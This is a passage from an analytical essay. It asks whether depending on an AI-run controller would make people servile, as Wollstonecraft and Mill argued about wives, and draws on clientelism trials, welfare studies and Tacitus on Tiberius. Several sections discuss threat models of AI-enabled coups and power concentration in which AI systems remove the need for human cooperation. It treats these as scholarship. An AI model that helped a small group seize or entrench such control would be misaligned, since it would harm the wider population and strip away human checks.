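The United States has tried this sort of monitoring on foreign students. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. That June the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to set their social media profiles to public. Students have a lot at stake in their visas, and officials have wide discretion over them. The officials who decide can now also see posts that only friends would once have seen.

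That September a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. Non-citizen academics had testified at the trial that they held back from publishing or protesting. They may have feared the arrests they saw on the news more than any software, so the case does not isolate the effect of AI monitoring. But it suggests that people who mainly hope to avoid punishment keep quiet, which for these academics was safer and less unpleasant than praising the State Department.

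Britain has chosen a kind of monitoring that gives people much less reason to please anyone. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 allows the government to make banks flag the accounts of benefit claimants who seem to break the eligibility rules, for instance by having too much in savings. Many claimants will dislike this, and mistakes could hurt some of them badly. But a claimant cannot get around a savings limit by pleasing an official. If we keep visibility at 1 and leave the monarch's other numbers unchanged, cutting discretion from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the incentive from 12.5 to 1.25.

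Employers monitor individuals too. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90 percent of the American firms, but only 40 percent of the Japanese ones, used at least one piece of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The definition includes ordinary tools, and the respondents were managers, so the survey doesn't show whether workers became more ingratiating. An employee who can find another job also has less at stake than a dependant of the only controller in the country.

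### Asking the mayor for water

Politicians in north-east Brazil got round the attention limit without any software, by using go-betweens. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) studied poor rural households in the region's dry zone, where people often turn to local politicians in a drought or an illness. The municipalities in the sample had 49,000 people on average, so a mayor working around the clock would have less than eleven minutes a year for each. But city councillors often act as go-betweens for mayors, and about 70 percent of the people surveyed said that a mayoral candidate's representatives had visited their home during the 2012 campaign. Just over a fifth had asked a candidate for a private benefit that year. A third of the requests concerned health care and a quarter concerned water. Politicians granted about half of all requests.

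Mayors and councillors in the region often favour people who support them politically. Voting is electronic and secret, so supporters who want politicians to remember them have to show their loyalty in other ways. Nearly half of those surveyed had worn a candidate's sticker or shirt, hung a flag or banner on the house, painted a wall, or carried campaign material at a rally. These displays are risky, because a winner may pass over somebody who wore the loser's shirt. They are the nearest thing in the study to ingratiation, although some people who paint their walls must simply like the candidate. They were also more common where the drought was worse, with the share of people declaring support 6.6 percentage points higher in places where rainfall was one standard deviation lower. This is only a correlation, and politicians also offered more handouts in the drier places, so it may reflect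 the politicians' behaviour as well as the voters'.

The researchers ran a randomised trial to find out what happens when people need politicians less. They worked with a Brazilian non-governmental organisation to build cisterns, concrete tanks that hold up to 16,000 litres of rain collected from the roof. The sample was 1,308 households without reliable drinking water, in 425 neighbourhood clusters across 40 municipalities. The researchers picked 189 clusters at random, and every participating household in them was to get its own cistern. An international development agency paid for the cisterns, and local politicians had no say in who got one. Interviewers questioned the adults in late 2012, just after the municipal elections, and again a year later.

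In the comparison group, 17.7 percent of people asked a politician for a private benefit in a given year. In the clusters chosen to receive cisterns, the figure was 3.0 points, or 17 percent, lower. Requests for things other than water fell by 2.7 points. Among people who had talked to a local politician at least once a month before the campaign began, requests fell by 10.9 points, from a base of 28.5 percent. The researchers detected no change among everyone else.

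We should expect the concentration in that group if stake and visibility multiply. A cistern lowers the stake, and this should matter most for people whom a politician knows. Suppose it lowers the stake from 50 to 40 while discretion and responsiveness stay at 0.5. The incentive then falls from 12.5 to 10 for somebody with a visibility of 1, but only from 0.125 to 0.1 for somebody with a visibility of 0.01, which is too small a change to notice.

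This finding depends on the researchers' choice to treat monthly conversation as a sign that somebody is in an exchange relationship with a politician. Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom (2023), in *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*, reproduced the main results, but the evidence for this mechanism was no longer statistically significant when they counted only people who had even more frequent contact. They add that the original researchers later convinced them, with further checks, that the result holds under other definitions.

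Oddly, the effect also did not shrink when the gap in cistern ownership did. By late 2012, 68 percent of the households chosen for cisterns had one, against 20 percent of the comparison households. A federal programme then built many more, and a year later the figures were 91 and 65 percent. The gap had nearly halved, but the difference in requests was about 3 points in both years. Perhaps people who had owned a cistern for longer had got out of the habit of asking. But the yearly estimates are imprecise, and the lack of change could easily be due to chance.

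Bobonis and colleagues also studied votes. Because election officials assign each voter to a particular machine, the researchers could compare machines in the same polling place that had served different numbers of people from the chosen clusters. They estimate that being in one of these clusters made a person about 10 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. The margin of error is wide, and a version of the analysis with more municipalities gives 7.6 points. People in the clusters did not rate the mayor any less honest or competent, at least when an interviewer asked them.

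The votes matter because they are secret. People may wear a campaign shirt just to impress the mayor, but they can't impress him with a vote he doesn't see. So dependence seems to have affected what people did in private, which sounds more like Mill's account than Scott's. But people could vote this way without any change of character. Someone who has flown the mayor's flag all summer, and may need medicine next year, has good reason to want him to win.

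In other ways the trial bears only loosely on the character argument. Asking for medicine is not flattery, and people can do it with dignity. The trial also built only about 14 cisterns in each municipality, so mayors had no reason to change their tactics. If every household got a cistern, a mayor might look for another favour to hand out, and an AI controller who enjoyed having petitioners could do the same.

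*Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that randomised audits of Brazilian politicians reduced both campaign handouts and citizens' demands for private goods. Audits don't directly supply citizens with water, so the most likely explanation is that they leave politicians less free to use public money as they please.

### A caseworker for each client

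Welfare offices overcome the attention limit by giving clients an official who knows their case. *Lessons of Welfare* (Soss, 1999) compared two American programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) paid cash to poor families, most of them headed by single mothers, and gave local caseworkers a good deal of discretion over each case. Social Security Disability Insurance paid disabled people who had worked, under national rules and with little personal supervision. In long interviews with about fifty clients, Soss found that people learned from their programme whether it was wise to assert themselves. Disability clients tended to think the agency would respond if they raised a problem, while AFDC clients tended to think complaining was useless or risky. Both groups assumed the rest of government worked the same way, and Soss argues that this helps explain who takes part in politics.

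An AFDC mother was in some ways in a wife's position, since one official could affect much of her income and ask about her private life. Mill says that wives hardly ever dared to use the laws against violent husbands, because a woman who won her case went straight back under her husband's power, and nothing provoked ill-treatment more than complaint. An AFDC mother who won an argument with her caseworker might likewise have to deal with the same caseworker the next month. But clients mostly learned to avoid drawing attention to themselves. After Congress replaced AFDC in 1996 with a stricter programme, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), some mothers were careful about what they told their caseworkers, and left out or altered details that might cost them money. Wollstonecraft would have recognised this as cunning, but it was closer to concealment than to flattery, since caseworkers,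 unlike husbands, did not expect to be adored.

A few dozen interviews cannot rule out that people who were already less confident were more likely to end up on AFDC. *From Policy to Polity* (Bruch, Ferree and Soss, 2009) addressed this with a much larger survey of low-income families, which recorded personal difficulties, such as domestic violence and substance abuse, that might lead somebody both to claim welfare and to avoid politics. The paper compared TANF, whose caseworkers had substantial discretion over obligations, benefits and punishments, with Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a role on local councils, and public housing, which works mostly by rules. It concludes that the programmes themselves affect how much people take part in civic and political life, and that the effects are better when clients can share in decisions and check arbitrary ones.

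Public housing is the programme most like a distant controller that follows rules. Tenants had little contact with officials, and according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Receiving Aid, Receiving Respect*, the researchers did not expect public housing to raise or lower people's engagement. An older study of AFDC also suggests that being left alone helps. Handler and Hollingsworth, in *The Administration of Social Services in AFDC*, found that most of the women felt well disposed towards their caseworkers, perhaps partly because they seldom saw them. Where caseworkers intervened and regulated more, women reported hostility and annoyance. Women who told a researcher that they resented their caseworkers may still have been very polite to them, as Scott would expect.

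The American results do not hold everywhere. Elisabeth Gidengil, a political scientist at McGill University, reports a survey of 1,692 people in Ontario in *How Do Experiences with Government Programs Shape Political and Civic Engagement* (Midwest Political Science Association). She deliberately included many people who had used needs-based programmes. Welfare recipients were the most likely to report bad experiences with the office that ran their programme. Yet they were no less likely than other people to join a party, contact a politician, sign a petition or demonstrate, though they gave less to charity and differed in how much they volunteered. Bad experiences either made no difference to political activity or were associated with more of it.

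Gidengil suggests that Canadian programmes are more generous and less controlling than American ones, and that Canada has a viable social democratic party. The survey does not test these explanations, but the second fits Mill's point about combination. An angry claimant can turn to a party instead of keeping quiet or being nice to the official. If that explanation is right, a population that depended on an AI controller might keep its spirit as long as it had organisations of its own, even if the controller treated some people badly.

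These welfare studies measured whether dependants speak up, vote and join groups, which bears more directly on timidity than on cunning. None measured flattery. They also come from countries where the government that pays the benefit must face elections and most voters live on other income.

### One controller and many husbands

Sharing one master also makes one thing worse. English law gave every husband much the same powers, but husbands differed. If one husband in ten is a tyrant, about 100,000 of a million wives live with one. Suppose instead that one possible AI controller in ten is a tyrant, and that a country of a million people depends on a single controller. The average number of people under a tyrant is the same, but the actual number is either none or a million. If it is a million, nobody in the country is in a position to take in a sister who has run away.

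Husbands also differed in what they liked, so wives did not all pretend in the same way. One husband liked piety and another liked wit, and a woman could visit her neighbour and hear opinions that nobody had shaped to suit her own husband. Under one controller, everyone who wants to please has to please the same party in the same way. Residents would hear the approved opinions at work, at the shops and from their relations, without knowing who meant them. Even people who never flattered the controller might come to believe things because everybody around them seemed to. In his imagined history of serfs and lords, Mill expected people to mistake the result of training for human nature. People would make that mistake more easily if they knew nobody raised under a different master.

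Dependence on an AI controller would also be harder to escape. The law let an Englishwoman choose her husband, though only once, and she could refuse to marry if she had money of her own or could bear the poverty. Mill remarks that if a woman's whole life depends on getting a good master, she should logically be allowed to change masters until she finds one, though he adds that he is not recommending this. A resident born under an AI controller would not get even one choice. She might emigrate, but other countries usually want immigrants who can work, and they may not want her if AI systems do the work there too.

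With several controllers, the stake depends on how easily people can move between them. Suppose a resident gets 1,200 a month from one controller, another would give her 1,000, and moving would cost her the equivalent of 100 a month. If the first controller cuts her off completely, she loses 300 rather than 1,200, so she has a quarter as much reason to avoid offending it. Her stake falls only if the second controller will take her. If controllers share their files, the others may turn away a resident who has offended one of them, and her stake is then 1,200 again.

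For dependants, a single controller does have some advantages over a million husbands. Nobody could inspect every Victorian household, and two wives with the same complaint might never meet. Two residents whom one controller has treated differently can compare their payments and ask why. One law could also bind the controller for everyone at once, whereas Parliament could change the rights of wives but had little control over what happened inside the home. Such a law would be hard to pass and enforce, though. Few people had a private interest in the power of Mill's monarch, and he needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors who might refuse to obey him. A controller whose AI systems did those jobs would need fewer people to cooperate, and could read the messages of anyone planning to refuse.

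## What if the controller does not care about flattery?

An AI controller could read everything its dependants write without responding to their compliments. Plenty of officials process claims without noticing whether the claimant was polite. In the rough model of the incentive to ingratiate, such indifference lowers responsiveness. If a husband's responsiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.02 and nothing else changes, his wife's incentive falls from 40.5 to 1.62. So perhaps Wollstonecraft and Mill showed only that it is bad to depend on a vain master, and people who depended on an indifferent controller would have no reason to become servile.

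How far the argument applies depends a lot on why the controller is indifferent to flattery. A fixed rule may settle what everyone gets, so pleasing the controller changes nothing. The controller may dislike praise but reward something else, such as loyalty or usefulness. Or it may need nothing from the population because AI systems do both the work and the enforcing. The table gives invented figures for a resident in each situation, starting with a resident whose incentive matches the wife's.

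| Controller | Stake | Discretion | Visibility | Responsiveness | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys flattery | 90 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Has to follow a fixed rule | 90 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Dislikes praise, rewards loyalty: incentive to praise | 90 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Dislikes praise, rewards loyalty: incentive to look loyal | 90 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 32.4 |
| Needs nothing from anyone | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 |

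Under the fixed rule, responsiveness stays at 0.5 because the people who run the system may enjoy flattery as much as anyone but have no way to reward it. The controller who dislikes praise takes up two rows because someone unmoved by compliments may still respond to a display of loyalty. The self-sufficient controller has the greatest stake and discretion in the table, yet residents have almost no incentive to ingratiate themselves with it.

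### When a rule decides

In 1965 the social psychologists Edward Jones, Kenneth Gergen, Peter Gumpert and John Thibaut published an experiment on whether people ingratiate themselves less with a judge who has no discretion. Students played workers solving ambiguous problems under a supervisor who marked their answers. The experimenters told some students that the supervisor would use his own judgement as he went along, and others that he had settled the right answers beforehand. They also described him as caring either about people getting on together or about output. The students then learned his opinions and had a chance to give their own. They agreed with him most when his judgement was still open and they thought he valued getting on together. When he had already settled the answers, what he valued made much less difference.

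We should expect this result if the effects of discretion and responsiveness multiply. But the students had little to lose, and agreeing with a supervisor for part of an afternoon does not change anyone's character. The experiment tests the motive to ingratiate, but not whether years of acting on it would make people servile.

Good intentions are probably a weaker safeguard than a rule. Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* pooled earlier research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance ratings and a significantly stronger one on how much people liked the person ingratiating themselves. The effects varied with the tactic and how obvious it was. So a supervisor who means to judge only the work may do so fairly well, but not perfectly, and will still like the flatterer more.

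A published rule removes the reason to please the controller only if the controller cannot change the rule or make exceptions to it. Suppose a formula gives every resident 1,200 a month, and the controller reviews the formula each January. No resident can raise her own payment by charming the controller during the year. But a town that wants a better formula might hold a festival in the controller's honour in December, and anyone who stayed at home would be letting the neighbours down. If the controller also keeps a fund for medical emergencies and decides who gets help from it, people who are ill or have ill children have a reason to please the controller that their healthy neighbours lack.

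Residents also have to know that the rule exists. Suppose the controller's software raises one payment in ten each month without explanation, and the choice has nothing to do with what people write. If five million of ten million residents sent a message of thanks the month before, 500,000 of them will get a rise soon after thanking the controller. Another 500,000 people will get a rise without having written, but they will have no message to credit for it. Residents could easily come to believe that thanking works. A resident who believes that responsiveness is 0.5 has a perceived incentive of 40.5, even if the true incentive is 1.62 or zero.

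The controller cannot correct this just by announcing that flattery is useless, since vain people often claim to despise flattery. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, a conspirator says that when he credits Caesar with hating flatterers, Caesar agrees, "being then most flattered". A formula that let residents work out their own payments would be more convincing.

Flattery also takes little effort, so even a tiny chance of success can justify it. If a resident thinks there is a 2 percent chance that her 1,200 depends on a warm message, the message is worth 24 to her, and it takes a minute to write. An incentive of 1.62 is therefore enough to produce many thank-you notes. It probably isn't enough to make someone inform on her brother or spend her youth learning to please, which are closer to what worried Wollstonecraft and Mill.

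### The emperor who hated flattery

Tiberius, Roman emperor from AD 14 to 37, disliked flattery and got it anyway. The historian Tacitus described his reign in *The Annals* some eighty years after it ended. In AD 19, when the people of Rome protested about the cost of grain, Tiberius fixed the price for buyers and promised sellers a subsidy. He would not accept the title "Father of the Country" in return, and he rebuked people who called him "lord" or his work "divine". Tacitus concludes that speech became "constrained and devious" under a ruler who "feared freedom and hated flattery".

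That is A. S. Kline's 2017 translation. An older translation of Tacitus describes speech as "restricted and perilous" instead. The Latin word translated as "devious" or "perilous" is *lubrica*, slippery, which can mean either. The choice matters for the character argument because deviousness could become part of the speaker's character, whereas peril is a feature of his situation. In both translations, praise annoyed Tiberius and frankness alarmed him, so a prudent senator had to find something else to say.

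Tacitus reports that in AD 22, when Tiberius asked the Senate to give his son Drusus a share of his powers, the senators voted statues, altars, temples and arches. Quintus Haterius proposed displaying the day's resolutions in the Senate House in gold letters. This earned him only ridicule, and Tiberius singled out the gold lettering for criticism. Senators could evidently still vote the ordinary honours, but crude praise had become a mistake.

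Others offered the emperor more power. After the Senate convicted a governor, Gaius Silanus, Cornelius Dolabella proposed barring anyone of scandalous life from governing a province and letting the emperor judge who was fit. Tiberius refused, saying that emperors had enough powers and that rights shrink as powers grow. Yet in the same debate, out of regard for Silanus's family, he suggested exiling him to a milder island than the one the Senate had chosen. This was kind, but it also reminded the senators that much still depended on what Tiberius felt.

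Ateius Capito, an eminent lawyer, gave the subtlest performance. A Roman knight had been accused of treason for melting down a silver statue of the emperor to make tableware, and Tiberius refused to allow a trial. Capito protested openly. He said the emperor might overlook an insult to himself, but should not take the decision away from the Senate or let an injury to the state go unpunished. Tacitus calls this "a show of freedom". Capito was defying Tiberius by demanding harsher punishment for a slight to Tiberius. Tiberius saw through it and upheld his veto. When a ruler is known to despise flattery, flatterers have to disguise it as candour, which takes more cunning than open praise.

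Some of the praise went instead to Sejanus, Tiberius's minister and the commander of his guard. Tiberius admired him and credited him with keeping a fire at Pompey's Theatre from spreading, and the Senate voted Sejanus a statue there.

Tacitus says that leading and lesser senators alike competed to make "the most excessive and repulsive proposals". He also reports a tradition that Tiberius used to mutter in Greek as he left the Senate House, "Oh, men made for slavery!" The older version that Classical Wisdom reprints has "How ready these men are to be slaves." Tacitus's Latin word is *paratos*, which means ready or prepared. "Made for slavery" suggests that the senators were born servile, which is what Wollstonecraft's and Mill's opponents thought about women. "Ready" allows that something had made them servile, and that Tiberius himself may have been part of the cause.

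This example is uncertain evidence. Tacitus was a senator who had lived under a later tyrant, he rarely gives Tiberius the benefit of the doubt, and he reports the muttered remark only as a tradition. The senators had also spent decades under Tiberius's predecessor, Augustus, and may have learned to flatter then. That would support Wollstonecraft's belief that habits of pleasing outlast the person they were meant to please, but it would also mean that the example is not a fair test of how people behave under a ruler who dislikes flattery.

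Fear is another possible cause. When Silanus stood trial for extortion, his accusers added charges of treason, which kept his relatives from defending him. Something similar but milder happens in modern workplaces. *The impact of abusive supervision on employee counterproductive work behavior* (2025) describes earlier findings that employees whose supervisors abused them over a long period were more inclined to ingratiate themselves, apparently to reduce the hostility. Employees could do this even if their supervisors did not enjoy flattery, as long as they thought it might help.

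However, the servility coincided with what Tacitus considered the best part of Tiberius's reign. Donne's *Tacitus* quotes the historian's verdict that for about eight years Tiberius let leading senators debate freely, checked flattery of himself and promoted men on merit. The gold letters and Capito's protest both date from those years. If the verdict is right, years of fairly good treatment from a ruler who disliked praise were not enough to make the Senate candid. Senators also made little use of the freedom they had. Appleby's *Unbecoming Conduct* recounts that when luxury became a public worry in AD 22, the Senate referred the question to Tiberius. That looks more like disuse of their faculties than ingratiation.

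Ordinary Romans sometimes behaved differently. When soldiers brought home the ashes of Germanicus, the emperor's popular nephew and adopted son, crowds lined the road and people wept as they felt inclined. Tacitus says they weren't flattering Tiberius, since everyone knew he was secretly glad of the death. Under the model, they could be sincere because Tiberius could watch a few hundred senators but not a crowd. An AI controller that disliked praise but valued loyalty could watch the crowd too.

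### When the controller needs nobody

Tiberius needed senators to govern provinces and soldiers to defend them, so he had reason to care who was loyal. An AI controller might have no such reason. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote *AI-enabled Coups* (2025) with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that December, she explained why AI might remove the need for cooperation. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company the size of Amazon currently needs many willing helpers, which limits how abhorrent the project can be. Hadshar expects AI systems to remove that limit.

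She also points out that most people have bargaining power because they can sell their labour. A government can lock them up, but it cannot take their ability to work and give it to someone else. If AI systems do everything of economic value, that ability becomes worthless to the people in power. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies would not depend on citizens' taxes either, and Hadshar compares it to autocracies that live on oil revenue. She expects a country such as the United States to keep its elections, but imagines candidates competing over who will offer the nicest handouts while a small group of oligarchs decides what matters.

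This is a forecast about AI systems much more capable than those of 2025. Hadshar says she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if the technology stopped advancing. She also accepts that nearly everyone would lose from such concentration and would have reason to prevent it, but she doubts they would coordinate in time.

If she is right, residents would lose their reason to flatter the controller when it stopped needing their cooperation. A president who depends on ten generals watches them for signs of disloyalty, so each general can gain by seeming loyal. A controller guarded by its own machines learns nothing useful from a retired plumber's loyal speech. In the last row of the table, the plumber's incentive is 2, although the controller could ruin him at any moment.

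The plumber could then call the controller a fool in the street and nobody would stop him, but he would still not be independent in Wollstonecraft's sense. To her, independence also meant having work that other people relied on, and he has none. A controller indifferent to his insults and his praise would also be indifferent to his warning about a faulty water treatment plant, unless it happened to value water quality for its own sake. He no longer has to be servile, but only because what he says has no effect.

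Even so, this would be better for his character than life in Tiberius's Senate. He has no reason to lie, his friends have no reason to lie to him, and he can form an honest opinion of the controller. Insignificance may damage him in other ways, such as by leaving his faculties unused, but the charge that dependence makes people cunning does not apply to him.

The transition could be worse than what follows it. Suppose a government that employs 100,000 soldiers and officials plans to replace all but 1,000 of them with AI systems over five years. A hundred people would compete for each remaining job, and the controller would probably keep those it trusts most. Hadshar mentions layoffs in which AI systems loyal to a few people at the top replace a company's staff. During the five years, people would have more reason than ever to display loyalty, because most of them would soon be unnecessary.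 Afterward, the remaining 1,000 would be something like a court, and each would know how easy they were to replace.

Another difficulty is that a self-sufficient controller might still want things, as people who need nothing do. An employer who likes a flatterer still has some reason to promote the better worker, because he has a business to run. A controller that needs no work from anyone has no such reason. If it wanted to favour some residents over others, liking them would be one of the few grounds left, and Gordon found that ingratiation works best at increasing liking.

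The dependants might have a lot to gain from being liked. In *How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?*, a 2026 debate with Seth Herd on the forum LessWrong, a contributor who writes as cousin_it imagines a ruler so rich in territory and resources that he can easily spare some for his favourite creatures. The ruler could keep some people and discard the rest, or create new creatures that he likes better, and nobody would have any recourse. A person's usefulness would not affect her fate, but the ruler's taste could decide it. She would be closer to the wife Mill describes than to a medieval serf, whose lord needed the harvest.

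A self-sufficient controller therefore removes the reason to seek its favour only if it also has no favourites. A committee, or a company whose managers follow procedure, might have none, but an individual is less likely to go a lifetime without any.

### What flattery does to the flattered

Wollstonecraft also considered how power affects the person who holds it. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, she writes that the importance of duties to others "will scarcely be felt" by someone "cajoled out of his humanity by the flattery of sycophants". She thinks most people discover their faults because others complain or withdraw their respect. A rich man is respected for his wealth whatever he does, so he can neglect his duties without noticing any loss. She says that husbands who can enjoy "spaniel-like affection" have little delicacy, and that love dies when anyone tries to buy it.

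Flattery also leaves rulers badly informed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was keen to hear good news about meat, and in 1959 the party chief of the Ryazan region promised to triple its meat deliveries within the year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which wrecked production afterwards.

A controller who did not care for flattery would escape some of this. He would not mistake applause for esteem, and he might ask harder questions about the meat. But Tiberius also disliked flattery, and by Tacitus's account he came to despise the people who advised him. Contempt can weaken a ruler's sense of obligation as surely as vanity can, since it's easy to stop listening to men one thinks are ready to be slaves. Nor was Tiberius any better informed, because he feared freedom, and a senator who offered a frank opinion would have provoked that fear.

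Wollstonecraft also describes a way for the powerful to go wrong without flattery. She complains that among the upper ranks "every duty is done by deputies, as if duties could ever be waved [waived]". A landlord whose steward deals with the tenants never has to look at a leaking roof, so he misses whatever he might have learned from mending it. AI systems would be very good deputies. A controller could use them to feed and house ten million people with one instruction and never think about any of them again. Those people would be much better off than the landlord's tenants, but in Wollstonecraft's view the controller would have gained no virtue by providing for them.

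### Whether secure power improves people

Herd argues, in his half of the debate, that secure power probably purifies, meaning that it would make rulers better. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that their conduct and eventually their character depend heavily on how safe they feel. On his account, no ruler in history has been safe, because they all had rivals, and competing for power made them worse. A person with secure power and an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have nobody to fear and could have the truth "for the asking".

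He puts the chance of a truly horrible person gaining such control at 1 to 10 percent, but says his uncertainty is large and wants the question studied further. He defends concentrated control as safer than giving everyone an AI that could build new weapons. He and cousin_it agree that it would be better not to build such systems at all, or to build ones that follow good values rather than simply obeying their owners. They exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over roughly a month, and each revised in response to the other's latest version, so both were addressing the other's actual position.

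cousin_it replies that subjects have usually fared worse when power was more absolute. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so cousin_it blames the size of the power gap and not the ruler's temperament or circumstances. Herd's ruler would not need to exploit anyone for rubber, but cousin_it observes that the early United States did not need the Native Americans' labour either. And he doubts that the ruler would ask for the truth. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, he says, and a yes-man AI would let them spiral off into a world of their own, probably one in which other people seemed less important or less real.

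Leopold treated the Belgians and the Congolese differently partly because there was money in rubber, and Herd could say that this sort of pressure would vanish. But the Belgians also had a parliament and the Congolese did not, which supports cousin_it. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because one case cannot show which difference mattered more.

Tacitus wrote that Tiberius feared freedom and hated flattery, which helps to show where Herd and cousin_it disagree. Herd's ruler has no reason to fear freedom, since nobody can overthrow him, so people could tell him what they thought. If he also hated flattery, he would be about the best controller one could hope for. But cousin_it mentions a ruler who wants to do good and imposes his religion or ideology on everyone. That ruler might be secure and unmoved by compliments, and his subjects would still have good reason to fake the beliefs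 he wanted.

Husbands may be a better test of Herd's claim than kings, although neither debater mentions them. An English husband in 1792 had nearly secure power within his house. His wife could not depose him, no rival could take his place, and the law backed him for life. Wollstonecraft and Mill thought that this made husbands worse, which counts against the idea that security purifies. But Mill also says that many couples lived as equals anyway, which is what Herd would predict of basically decent people. Husbands were also insecure outside the house, where they had debts and employers, and some surely brought their humiliations home. So the evidence from marriage is mixed, and it comes from two critics of marriage.

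One commenter on the debate objected that comfort breeds complacency, because moral progress usually comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions, which people face more often from necessity than by choice. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks an AI for and never matures unless he asks to. Wollstonecraft held much the same view of necessity, and she would have seen the child as similar to the heir to a large estate.

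Herd answered that he did not expect anyone's values to change, and that the average person's existing values, applied with great power and intelligence, would be enough to produce good things for others. This claim is weaker than the one in his statement, that rulers become better people over time, and it may well be more plausible. But it is about how a ruler would treat people, and Wollstonecraft was asking what power does to the ruler. A ruler could keep everyone comfortable out of mild goodwill and still be idle and vain.

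Another commenter pointed out that many people who are safe from violence and hunger still worry about what others think of them, and suggested that a dictator might want to shape the culture so that people kept thinking highly of him. Herd called this a good point. He thought the easiest way for the ruler to win good opinions would be to give people what they wanted, though the ruler could instead have the AI find a way to force everyone to think well of him. Herd doubted that forced admiration would satisfy somebody who wanted approval. Mill's husbands also wanted more than forced obedience, but they got it by training girls, not by freeing their wives.

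## What changes when AI systems decide on the controller's behalf?

Tiberius heard the flattery in the Senate himself, but an AI controller with ten million dependants might never hear any. It could state its aims in general terms, such as that everyone should have a home and enough to eat, and that people who do more for their neighbours should get something extra. Designers would turn those aims into training and instructions for AI systems. The systems would go through each resident's records, which costs little even for ten million people, decide that one should get 1,150 this month and another 1,300, and send the money. A resident who disagreed would probably have to take it up with another AI system. The controller would see only summaries, such as the average payment and the number of complaints, and might revise its aims after reading them.

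Residents would depend on the controller as much as before, but AI systems would judge them while the controller held the power. In the marriages Wollstonecraft and Mill describe, the husband both judged his wife and held power over her.

### Rewarding what "makes sense"

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, briefly suggested something like this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects people to keep useful work for some time after AI systems can do most of a job better. In the long run, though, he thinks the systems will become so capable and cheap that people will no longer have such work, and society will need another way to share out what the systems produce. One possibility he mentions is an economy of AI systems that give people resources according to what the systems think "makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately derived from human values.

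He lists this, without recommending it, alongside a large universal basic income, which he suspects would be only a small part of a solution, and "Whuffie points", a reputation currency from a science fiction novel. He says all of these have "tons of possible problems" and that nobody can know whether they make sense without a lot of experimentation. He adds that exploitative or dystopian outcomes are possible and that people will probably have to fight to prevent them.

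The character argument applies very differently to a basic income than to a system of rewards. A basic income pays everyone the same, so nobody gets more by being a particular sort of person. A system that rewards whatever it finds worth rewarding has to judge each person, which gives each person a reason to care about its judgment. The strength of that reason would depend on the amounts. Amodei expects the total to be gigantic, and if even the smallest share were secure and enough to live well on, residents would have much less at stake than an English wife had.

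In *All Watched Over* (2026), a July post on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, objects to Amodei's suggestion. He writes that it seems to make AI systems into parents, who provide for their human children and decide how to reward or punish them. Such an "AI parent" looks to him "rather close to a benevolent dictator". Barak acknowledges that Amodei is uncertain. He wants no single party to have a monopoly on intelligence, and he says that a model's personality, however good, never replaces the democratic process.

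Wollstonecraft would have had her own objection to the parent. She promised not to treat her female readers as if they were in "a state of perpetual childhood". Parents normally raise their children to leave home. An AI system that supported people for life would not prepare them to do without it unless somebody gave it that aim.

Barak also asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself would rule the "country of geniuses in a data center" that Amodei imagines. If nobody could change what the systems reward, the AI would rule, which is a separate case. If a company or government could retrain the systems or rewrite their instructions, it would be an AI controller, and the systems would be more like its staff.

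### Nobody to charm

Suppose that in 1792 a husband takes a post in India and leaves his wife at home with a steward. He also leaves a written list of what she is to have: so much for food, so much for coal, a new gown at Easter. The steward may not depart from the list. The wife still gets nearly everything from her husband, so her stake is still 90. The steward sees her every day, which keeps visibility at 1, and he likes a compliment as much as the next man, so responsiveness stays at 0.5. But he decides almost nothing. If discretion falls from 0.9 to 0.1, to allow for the odd entry that he has to interpret, her incentive to ingratiate falls from 40.5 to 4.5:

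90 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 4.5

She can be short with him at breakfast and still get her gown.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argued in 2022 that AI systems could do much the same for citizens. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) summarises their reasons: algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone, they remove the need for officials to use discretion in applying the law, and they remove the effects of mood, hunger and pride on human judgement. For the character argument, whether the algorithm has a will matters less than whether people get to use their own. The steward has a will, but the wife can ignore it because he has nothing to decide.

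Dutch student grants show what an office is like when officials make the decisions themselves. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials used to award them. The ministry regarded a grant more as a favour than as a right. Officials judged whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough, and how much to give. They knew most of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In some cases the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis focus on the officials rather than on how students tried to impress them, but a student who had heard about these cases would surely have avoided arriving by car.

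In the mid-1960s the department began using computers to store information and print decisions, and the machines gradually took over more of the work. Other Dutch agencies went further. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decide about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, and that in 2014 they made 77 percent of child benefit decisions, which a mother could not sway by being pleasant.

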